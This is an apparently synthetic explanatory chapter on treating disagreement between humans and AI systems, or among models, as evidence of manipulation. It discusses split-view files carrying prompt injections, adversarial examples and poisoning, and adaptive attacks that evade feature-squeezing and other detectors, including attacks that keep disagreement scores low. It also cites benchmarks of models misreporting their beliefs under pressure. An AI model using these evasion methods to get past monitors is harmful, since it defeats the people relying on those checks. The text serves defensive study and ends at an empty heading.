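# Disagreement between people and AI systems over the same evidence as a sign of manipulation

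## What a disagreement can show, and how to measure it

When a person and an AI system read the same file and reach different answers, one possible reason is that someone has tampered with the file. For example, cell B9 of a budget spreadsheet might store the total as 1,000,000 but use a number format that makes Excel divide by one thousand before display, so a person who opens the file sees $1,000. A language model usually gets its text from an extractor, a program that pulls out a file's contents. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) ran seven spreadsheet extractors on a cell of this kind, and six passed on 1,000,000. A model given that text would report a budget of a million dollars to a person who thinks they are approving a thousand.

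An attacker could format a spreadsheet so that a model reads a stored number that human reviewers don't see. But accountants use the same format every day to show figures in thousands, and it produces the same disagreement between the model and the reviewers. Li examined 917 ordinary spreadsheets from public collections, and in 7% of them a displayed value differed materially from the stored one.

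In this section, "disagreement" means that a person and an AI system, or two AI systems, give different answers about the same item. How much a disagreement should raise suspicion of manipulation depends on how often manipulation causes disagreement and how often honest error does. It also depends on what an attacker can do if they know that someone will compare the two answers.

### Where two readings part

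In the spreadsheet case, the two readers received different data. A file that shows one text to a person and delivers a different text to a model is a split-view document, a name adapted from the "split-view PDFs" of *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026). The text that only the model receives may contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads to give it instructions that its user did not give. It may also contain no instruction and just be a different number, as in the spreadsheet. In both cases, the first check is a mechanical comparison of the two inputs, done before any argument about who read them better.

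Two readers can also interpret identical data differently. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, often by a change too slight for a person to notice. Sometimes the input is clean, but someone has poisoned the model's training data by planting or altering examples to change how the model later behaves. In that case, comparing the inputs each reader received won't reveal the tampering.

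The remaining possibility is that one reader reports something other than what it concluded. The final answers alone aren't enough to tell a false report from an honest misreading. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests models for false reports by asking them a question under a prompt that pressures them to deceive, and again under a neutral prompt. If the neutral answer stays consistent across related questions, it counts as the model's belief. The benchmark measures honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. People misreport too, and *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) includes coercion, bribery and disgruntled employees among the ways to attack a system that relies on human overseers.

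### What a manipulation can do to two readers

A manipulation that works has four possible outcomes.

| The manipulation fools | Do the answers differ? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | Yes | A spreadsheet built to give the model an inflated total |
| Only the person | Yes | A misleading web page that an AI agent reads correctly |
| Both, differently | Yes | A doctored photograph that each reader takes for a different wrong object |
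| Both, alike | No | A forged invoice whose figures match everywhere in the file |

Disagreement can expose every row in the table except the last. But it cannot show whether the person or the AI system was manipulated, and letting the person overrule the system by default is a mistake whenever the person is the target. Ditz and colleagues argue more generally that human oversight adds another attack surface. The usual way to manipulate people on the web is with dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they did not intend.

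A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two readers who are both fooled always agree. If an attack fools the model on a share *m* of items, the person on a share *h*, and both on a share *b*, and neither reader makes any other mistakes, their answers differ on a share *m* + *h* − 2*b*. Suppose an attack fools the model 90% of the time and the person 5% of the time, always on items where the model is also fooled. They then disagree on 85% of items. If the attacker improves the attack until it fools the person 60% of the time, again only where the model is fooled, disagreement drops to 30% even though the attack has become far more dangerous.

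### Innocent causes

Some disagreements come from ordinary error, without anyone manipulating the person or the AI system. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) collects medical examples. Doctors with burnout or fatigue report more major errors, and the accuracy of language models changes when the same clinical facts appear in a different order.

People disagree with one another about ambiguous items, so their rate of disagreement is a useful baseline for judging how often they disagree with a model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used images generated to provoke disagreement. Participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time and with the models 67.3% of the time. Ambiguity can account for about 19 points of the disagreement with the models. The other 14 points need another explanation, which for these images was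 that people and models categorize differently.

When a person and an AI differ in skill, most of their disagreements come from the less skilled one's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts items by whether the person, the AI, both or neither got them right. On most of its datasets, including one of graduate-level science questions, far more items were answered correctly only by the AI than only by people, so a disagreement usually points to a human mistake. The same sorting shows whether people and AI err on different items, which is called complementarity and means that a good combination would beat either alone.

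Wrong reference labels can also produce disagreements. Many datasets store a human judgement as the official answer, and researchers count every departure from it as a model's error. If the label is wrong, a model that answered correctly is marked as mistaken. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.5% of the items in one answer key as candidate label errors. In a dataset where manipulation is rarer than that, wrong labels alone could outnumber the attacks.

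### Hit rates, false alarms and odds

A disagreement alarm is a rule that treats disagreement as a reason to check an item for manipulation. The rule is needed because people who see a disagreement may not act on it. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) showed participants the separate outputs behind an AI system's combined advice. Conflict between those outputs carried information about the system's errors, but displaying it did not change participants' decisions, possibly because the interface never explained what a conflict meant.

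Three quantities describe how well an alarm works:

- Hit rate: the share of manipulated items on which the alarm goes off.
- False alarm rate: the share of untouched items on which the alarm goes off.
- Likelihood ratio: the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate.

The likelihood ratio is the number that answers the question about suspicion, through Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of manipulation after an alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

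Suppose 1% of 10,000 files are manipulated, and an alarm has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It goes off on 90 of the 100 manipulated files and 495 of the 9,900 untouched ones, so about 15% of the 585 alarms are real. Odds give the same result. The odds of manipulation before an alarm are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%) gives 18 to 99, or about 15%.

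An alarm raises the probability that a file is manipulated from 1% to 15%, which still means more than five false alarms for every real one. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.1%. These results depend heavily on the share of files that are manipulated. If 10% are, the same alarm is right two times in three; if 0.1% are, it is right less than 2% of the time.

Security researchers have the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch computers for break-ins. Recent detectors of attacks on AI show the same pattern, although they are single programs and do not compare two readers. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, the share of one detector's alarms that are real falls from 89.3% to 7.0% as attacks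 go from one input in ten to one in a thousand. Both figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 75, so the drop comes from attacks becoming rarer.

The false alarm rate depends on which untouched items the tester chose. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) flags 11.8% of ordinary agent runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of runs are attacks, it gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one, which implies a likelihood ratio of only about 4.

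Honest disagreement therefore limits how strongly an alarm can indicate manipulation. Even if an alarm never misses, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed one divided by its false alarm rate. If an alarm fired on every spreadsheet with a material gap between the shown and stored values, Li's 7% would cap the ratio at about 14. On one dataset in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people and a model disagreed about which of two chatbot replies was better around 40% of the time, so disagreement alone could multiply the odds of manipulation there by at most 2.5.

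*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates two ways to make an alarm more useful. The first is to reduce false alarms. In the paper's hypothetical deployment, one interaction in a thousand is an attack and the defence stops 90% of attacks, so cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of justified interventions from 8.3% to 47.4%. The second is to check only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common. Even if only 8% of interventions are justified, that may be good enough when the check is a phone call before a large bank transfer.

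### Keeping the two readings separate

Comparing two answers is useful only if the second adds something to the first. The comparison loses much of its value without a blind reading, which is a judgement made before seeing the other reader's answer or explanation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training and could ignore the model's advice. Those who received deliberately flawed advice on half of their cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice.

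Models' answers also shift towards people's answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, instructed a customized GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the model's list included all of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. The sample is small and both trials used models that are now old, but the results suggest withholding the other answer, which is easy to do, because an instruction to disregard it may not work. Where manipulation is a concern, seeing the other answer can do more harm than reducing accuracy by a few points. If an attacker fools one reader and that reader's answer persuades the other, there is no longer a disagreement to expose the attack.

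Blind readers can still fail together. Correlated errors are errors that two readers make on the same items more often than chance would predict. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study "false agreement", in which both readers accept the same false claim. If the readers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

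false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one reader accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, and disagreement exposes nine in ten of the better reader's mistakes. If the weaker reader instead makes every mistake the better reader makes, both accept 5%, and disagreement exposes none of them, even though each reader is as accurate as before.

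It does not take much correlation to matter. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record, case by case, whether the unaided clinician, the model, both or neither went wrong. In their made-up audit of 1,000 cases the clinician errs on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%, so chance alone would make them err together on 0.71%. They err together on 1.5%, about twice as often, and the formula above puts the correlation behind that doubling at only 0.1. (Two wrong diagnoses can still differ, so some of these cases would raise an alarm anyway.)

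Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found positively correlated errors between people and language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. People who overlook this correlation mistake the AI's agreement with them for independent confirmation, an error that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect.

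### Attackers who expect the check

An adaptive attacker knows the detection method and designs the attack to evade it. If disagreement between a person and an AI system triggers the alarm, the attacker would naturally try to fool both in the same way, which lowers the hit rate. The attacker can also keep the disagreement within the ordinary range, like one caused by a spreadsheet that displays values in thousands, so that a reviewer who sees the alarm dismisses it. A hit rate measured on attacks designed without regard to the alarm is therefore likely to overstate how often it catches attackers who plan for it.

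The timing of attacks also matters. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated a person who relies on an AI system over ten tasks and trusts it less after visible failures. The most effective attacker attacked only twice, with enough good answers in between for trust to recover. More frequent attacks did no better, because the simulated person stopped following the system. The simulation involved no human subjects and its trust rule is an assumption, so the best number of attacks means little outside it. Still, an attacker could plausibly prefer a few well-spaced disagreements to many.

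Very little research on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models, looks at the person and the model together. Fan and colleagues filtered a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 using 15 keywords such as "human" and "trust", which left 5,719. They compared the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics, checked the matches by hand, and found that 9 papers, about 0.1% of the full list, engaged meaningfully with human factors. None of the nine fell under "human-in-the-loop" or "impact on decision-making", the two topics closest to the question here.

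The count is probably too low. The researchers matched papers to topics using a similarity cutoff they chose, and their list covers only one preprint server. Their table shows no papers for 2021, but their bibliography includes a journal article from that year on how human readers and a diagnostic model handle adversarial medical images. Even several times as many papers would be a tiny share of the field. Most of the evidence on how people and AI systems read the same manipulated item has to come from separate fields, such as vision science, radiology, document security and the study of deceptive interfaces. Studies in these fields rarely measure both the hit rate and the false alarm rate on the same material.

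## Disagreement among several models

Comparing the answers of several AI systems takes less work than having a person check each one. The idea comes from software engineering. Engineers first proposed N-version programming in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output.

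Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two systems that each ran two programs and stopped when the programs differed. In the Airbus A310, a difference above a set threshold disconnected the slat and flap control after a delay. On the railways around Gothenburg, a difference turned the signals red. Both systems used disagreement to detect accidental faults. Nobody had to know which program was wrong, because stopping was safe either way.

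### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The case for N-version programming assumes that the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, they fail together on one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and checked the outputs against a 28th program that had been through several million tests.

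Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

The students worked separately but still made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. At least two overlooked one of the two angles (0° and 180°) at which three points lie on a line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and some appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

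Still, no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail. Comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure, and a majority vote would have been right every time. The overlap matters more with two or three programs, which is as many as most projects could afford. The experiment also tested versions of just one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some proponents of the method objected anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

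Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code reports that people are experimenting with the method again. If one model writes all the versions, they are presumably even less independent than those written by the 27 students.

### Feature squeezing

Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, but an attacker picks the inputs most likely to cause trouble. The clearest example of a disagreement detector for attacks is feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, designed to catch adversarial examples. It has a single image classifier read several versions of the same picture. Adversarial changes are often fine detail, so simplifying a tampered picture should change the classifier's answer, while simplifying a clean one should not. The method works as follows:

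1. Classify the original image. The classifier returns a list of probabilities, one per category, that add up to 1.
2. Make simplified copies of the image, for example one with fewer colour levels and one that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours.
3. Classify each copy with the same classifier.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and those of the original. This sum is the L1 distance. It runs from 0, when the two lists are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different category each time.
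5. Take the largest of these distances and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, but gives the smoothed copy 20% and 80%. The L1 distance between the two predictions is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The threshold for small colour photographs was 1.14, so the detector would flag this picture.

Xu and colleagues chose each threshold so that at most 5% of the legitimate images in the training half of their data exceeded it. They used the largest distance because different simplifications undo different attacks, and accepted that this could produce more false alarms. The table gives their results on the other half of the data and the likelihood ratios calculated from those results.

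| Images | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.2% | 4.0% | 25 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84.5% | 4.9% | 17 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 85.9% | 8.3% | 10 |

These hit rates are averages over a mixture of attacks, and the detector did much worse on some of them. On the small colour photographs, it caught every example from several of the newest attacks but only 21% from the fast gradient sign method, an older, simpler attack. The likelihood ratio for that attack alone is about 4. Xu and colleagues suspected that this method makes larger changes to the image, which survive the simplification. A single published hit rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the detector would catch an attacker whose method is unknown.

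### Attackers who know about the comparison

None of the attacks in the table took the detector into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested an early version of feature squeezing against adaptive attackers. An adaptive attacker looks for a small change that makes the classifier wrong in the same way on the original and on the simplified copies. This is harder than an ordinary attack, which only has to make the classifier wrong, but an attacker who knows the system can compute the detector's score and favour changes that keep it low.

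The attack succeeded on every image tested. On the small colour photographs, the tampered images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the untouched originals, so anyone relying on disagreement would have found the tampered images more trustworthy.

Xu and colleagues replied that many of the resulting images would look wrong to a person. They repeated the attack on handwritten digits with a much stricter threshold, and it succeeded 68% of the time. When they limited the change to any one pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate fell to 1%. They also chose the simplification partly at random, which cut the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three possible simplifications at once succeeded about 47% of the time, although the images looked even stranger.

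This reply adds a human reader, who would notice a strange image. It also depends on attacks continuing to distort images as visibly as the one Xu and colleagues tested. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports stronger attacks that got past the detector with minimal visible distortion.

Detectors with other designs did no better. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods and defeated all of them. They considered attackers who don't know the detector exists, those who know its design but not its trained parameters, and those who know everything. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker with full knowledge beat it every time, with image changes only about 10% larger.

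Hiding the detector's parameters gives limited protection because an adversarial example built for one model tends to fool others as well, even when they were trained quite differently. This tendency, called transfer, resembles the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's programs, except that an attacker causes the failures deliberately. In a study by He and colleagues of three detectors designed by different groups, examples that evaded one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Running all three together forced the attacker to make changes 60% larger, but these were still too small to see.

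### Would more varied readers help?

In theory, a majority vote among models that rely on different logic can resist an attack. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if an attack's success on each model is independent of its success on the others, the chance that it fools the majority falls exponentially as models join the vote. A second theorem gives a similar bound when the models are weakly correlated. But independence is the assumption that failed in 1986, and an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that violate it.

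Ensembles that looked varied have mostly done badly against attacks on the whole ensemble. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that defences which combine predictions on transformed inputs were less robust to adaptive attacks than expected. A more recent design, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", combines predictions from several layers of a network that receives the image at several noisy resolutions. Under a standard set of attacks, it classified 62% of images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more categories. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced those figures to 11% and 14% with attacks tailored to the defence.

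Much of the apparent robustness came from the rule for combining the predictions, which made it hard for an automatic attack to tell which changes to the image would help. Attacks developed against a version that simply averaged the predictions also worked on the real one. The figures here are corrected, because a bug in the first version of the evaluation allowed changes larger than the defence's stated limit. Feature squeezing and this defence both take all their readings from one network, so those readings are not very independent.

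Separate models can do better as long as the attacker targets only one of them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested four safety classifiers, which screen text for harmful content. When the researchers optimised an attack against one classifier, all the others diverged strongly from that classifier, and a disagreement alarm relies on this divergence. Whether two classifiers came from the same family explained only 1.1% of the variation in how far they diverged. With only four models, that isn't strong evidence against using models from different families. The results also don't apply to an attacker who targets all four at once.

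Some researchers now test defences from the start against attackers who know how the defence works. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this for stacks of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules. Its attackers optimise against the quantity each defence computes, except for one defence where this was beyond the budget. The hit rate of a disagreement alarm should be measured in a test like this.

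### Language models that share mistakes

Even without an attacker, two language models may be poor checks on each other. Raw agreement is a misleading way to measure this, because accurate models agree often just by being right. *Error consistency* corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models "agree" on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each model answers 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Suppose instead that, out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 850 and both are wrong on 50. They then agree on 90%, and κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. κ would be 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always failed on the same questions.

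Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although a disagreement alarm would catch them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CAPA that counts only matching answers as agreement and can also use the probabilities a model assigns to each option. On questions with four options, independent models that are both wrong pick the same wrong option a third of the time, so chance agreement in the example is 81.3%. Each model made 100 mistakes, 50 of them on questions the other also got wrong. If the two models chose the same wrong option on 40 of those 50 questions, CAPA is 0.41 and an alarm would miss 40 of each model's 100 mistakes. If they matched on only 17, about what random choice would give, CAPA is 0.29 and the alarm would miss 17.

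Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so using another company's model as a judge doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. They also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

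Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared a much larger group of models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Wrong answers overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated link.

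Some of this overlap may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. More accurate models make fewer real mistakes, so wrong official answers would account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes, which could exaggerate the trend.

Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, is an obvious remedy, but it did little to reduce false agreement in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. False agreement means that both models accept the same false claim. The test used 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged the same true and false claims. For this comparison, the researchers read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Pairing across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but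 false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second type of probe, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Mixing model families reduced false agreement by about one percentage point at best, while false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. The gain is small because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The other half is the overlap expected by chance given the two models' error rates. Someone choosing a second model would usually gain more from an accurate one than from an unrelated one. Even then, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. Adding more models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading judge models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

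They also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key, for example by asking both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses the error if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", because those answers are wrong but consistent. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and the check could certify only 2% to 11%.

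### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a single wrong option often drew many votes.

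The researchers' conclusion that majority voting does not help is a little too harsh. The vote included models that scored below 60%, yet it scored almost ten points higher than the average model, which scored about 75%. Only the four best models did better. Someone who doesn't know which model is best might reasonably prefer the vote.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers but voting cannot recover them. The figure is weak evidence for this, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

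The same results show how a disagreement alarm would behave on questions nobody has tampered with. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on 5. On the other 205, some were right and some wrong, so they must have disagreed. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would therefore have a false alarm rate of at least 67%, and its likelihood ratio for manipulation could not exceed 1.5 even if it caught every attack. Unanimity was much more informative about correctness, since at least 95% of unanimous answers were right.

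Problems with the questions caused some of the disagreements and shared errors. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models did not receive or to a ruling issued after their training data ended, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Similarity between models also depended more on ability than on company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits what Kim and colleagues found, and it makes the strongest models less useful as checks on one another than might be expected of models from different companies.

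### Disagreement that calls for a person

Disagreement among models may be a good way to find items that need human judgement, even if it is nearly useless for detecting manipulation. In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) argue that content moderation systems lose information when they settle disagreements by vote. They gave 600 social media posts to five AI agents running on the same model but instructed to emphasise different values, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove each post. The researchers compared these decisions with the spread of ratings that human annotators gave the same posts.

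The agents' disagreements did track people's. Where the agents differed, the human ratings had an average standard deviation of about 0.77, compared with 0.40 where the agents agreed. Sending posts to a person on the basis of disagreement alone found 92% of the contested ones. A more elaborate rule that also compared the agents' reasoning had a slightly better balance of missed posts and unnecessary referrals, with an F1 score of 0.55 against 0.50. (F1 combines the share of contested posts that a rule finds with the share of its referrals that are contested.)

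Sending posts to a person whenever the agents disagree saves little time, though, because the agents disagreed on 74% of the posts. The rule found 92% of contested posts, but its F1 score of 0.50 implies that only about 34% of the posts it referred were contested. A third of the sample, 200 posts, came from the group on which people disagreed most. If those were the contested posts, sending every post to a person would have achieved about the same F1 score.

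The relation between the agents' disagreement and people's is still useful, and a less sensitive alarm might make better use of it. But it finds posts that people honestly dispute, so most of them would be false alarms to someone looking for manipulation.

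## Images that people and models read differently

Models often share mistakes, so a person may be a better second reader than another model. This advantage seems greatest with images. In a well-known example, someone alters a photograph of a panda so slightly that no viewer could notice, and a classifier labels it a gibbon. Comparing the classifier's answer with a person's would expose the attack.

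### How a small change flips the answer

An image classifier turns pixel values into a probability for each category. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual attack. Making one pixel slightly redder barely changes the probabilities. But an attacker who has the model can calculate which change at each pixel raises the probability of the wrong category, and then change all the pixels together. No value, on its scale of 0 to 255, may change by more than a limit called ε (epsilon).

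These tiny changes add up. A colour image 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by one level can shift the classifier's score towards "gibbon" by the same small amount. If every change pushes the score towards "gibbon", the total shift is 150,528 times that amount. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about 388 times that amount (the square root of 150,528). Real classifiers are less regular, but the example shows why a directed change can affect the score far more than random noise of the same size, although both may look like faint grain to a person.

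In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether the orientation of an adversarial pattern matters. They added patterns to photographs to make models confuse pairs of categories such as cats and dogs. Between 57% and 89% of the time, the altered photographs fooled two models that had not been used to design the patterns. When the researchers turned the same patterns upside down before adding them, the two models changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

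One explanation is that models rely on faint patterns that help predict the category but that people don't use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises two findings that support this. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary photographs well, which suggests that the alterations carry real information. Removing these faint patterns from the training images made networks harder to fool but less accurate.

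Better design may not remove the problem entirely. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove that for any classifier of images *n* pixels wide and *n* pixels high, in every category but one, a small change is enough to alter the classification of all but a tiny fraction of images. The number of pixels that must be altered grows at most in proportion to *n*, while the image has *n*² pixels. In principle the result also applies to how people sort images. But as Veerabadran and colleagues point out, even if people and models both have such weaknesses, they need not have the same ones.

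If changes of this kind never affected people, every successful attack on the model would produce a disagreement, so comparing the model's answers with a person's would catch them all.

### People who see an image for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether image alterations designed to fool models also mislead people. They designed the alterations to fool ten models at once, and added a layer to each model that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The alterations were large enough to notice on the screen (ε = 32). Each of the 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing, and chose which of two categories it belonged to.

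In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered images than on clean images, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on images with the upside-down pattern. Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and the same number of people in each group, apparently based on the same data. They found that the error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher for the altered images than for the upside-down control.

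Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both available answers were wrong, to test whether damage to the picture explained the extra errors. For example, they altered a photograph of an aeroplane so that the models classified it as a dog, then asked participants to choose between cat and dog. In all three pairs of categories, people chose the category the attacker intended more than half the time, so the alterations were pushing them towards it.

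People generally gave the right answer when they had unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task online without a time limit and found slightly more errors on the altered images (13.5%) than on the control images (8.9%). They accept that such a strong alteration may simply have hidden useful parts of the picture. Anyone reviewing images for tampering would have far longer than 63 milliseconds, so the 2018 result barely weakens the case for a human check.

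### People who guess the machine's answer

People may also be able to see what misled the model. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In seven, participants heard about a machine that sometimes names pictures in surprising ways, and tried to guess its answers. In the other, they said what they saw. Several experiments used "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a classifier confidently names as familiar objects.

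In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random one. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how many people and images scored above chance in each experiment.

| Images and task | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
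| Fooling images: guess among 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Patterns like television static | 81% | 100% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 87% | 100% |
| Computer-rendered objects with an altered surface | 83% | 78% |

These percentages are the share of people who did better than chance, by however little, not the rate at which people agreed with the machine. With 48 labels, chance is about 2%, so someone could beat it and still disagree with the machine about most of the images.

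*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* criticises the findings on similar grounds. It finds that agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between images, and suggests that participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. In five further experiments, agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the available answers and other details of the design.

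People who can guess the machine's label don't necessarily believe it. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. In one of their images, a patch in the corner of a photograph of a subway train makes a classifier label the photograph a milk can. A person may see something can-like in the patch and still answer "train", so the person and the classifier still disagree. The patch also gives the person another reason to suspect tampering.

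Zhou and Firestone note that some adversarial images "make sense" once a viewer knows the machine's label. A reviewer who sees the label first may find it more plausible than they should, which is a good reason to have reviewers interpret the image before showing them the label.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. But they point out that slightly rotating or resizing such an image usually restores the model's right answer, so these attacks may be less useful outside a computer. They conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to the false category when an attack is visible, works under varied conditions and fools a model with human-level accuracy. If that is right, people have the best chance of noticing the attacks that work best in the physical world.

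### People who take their time

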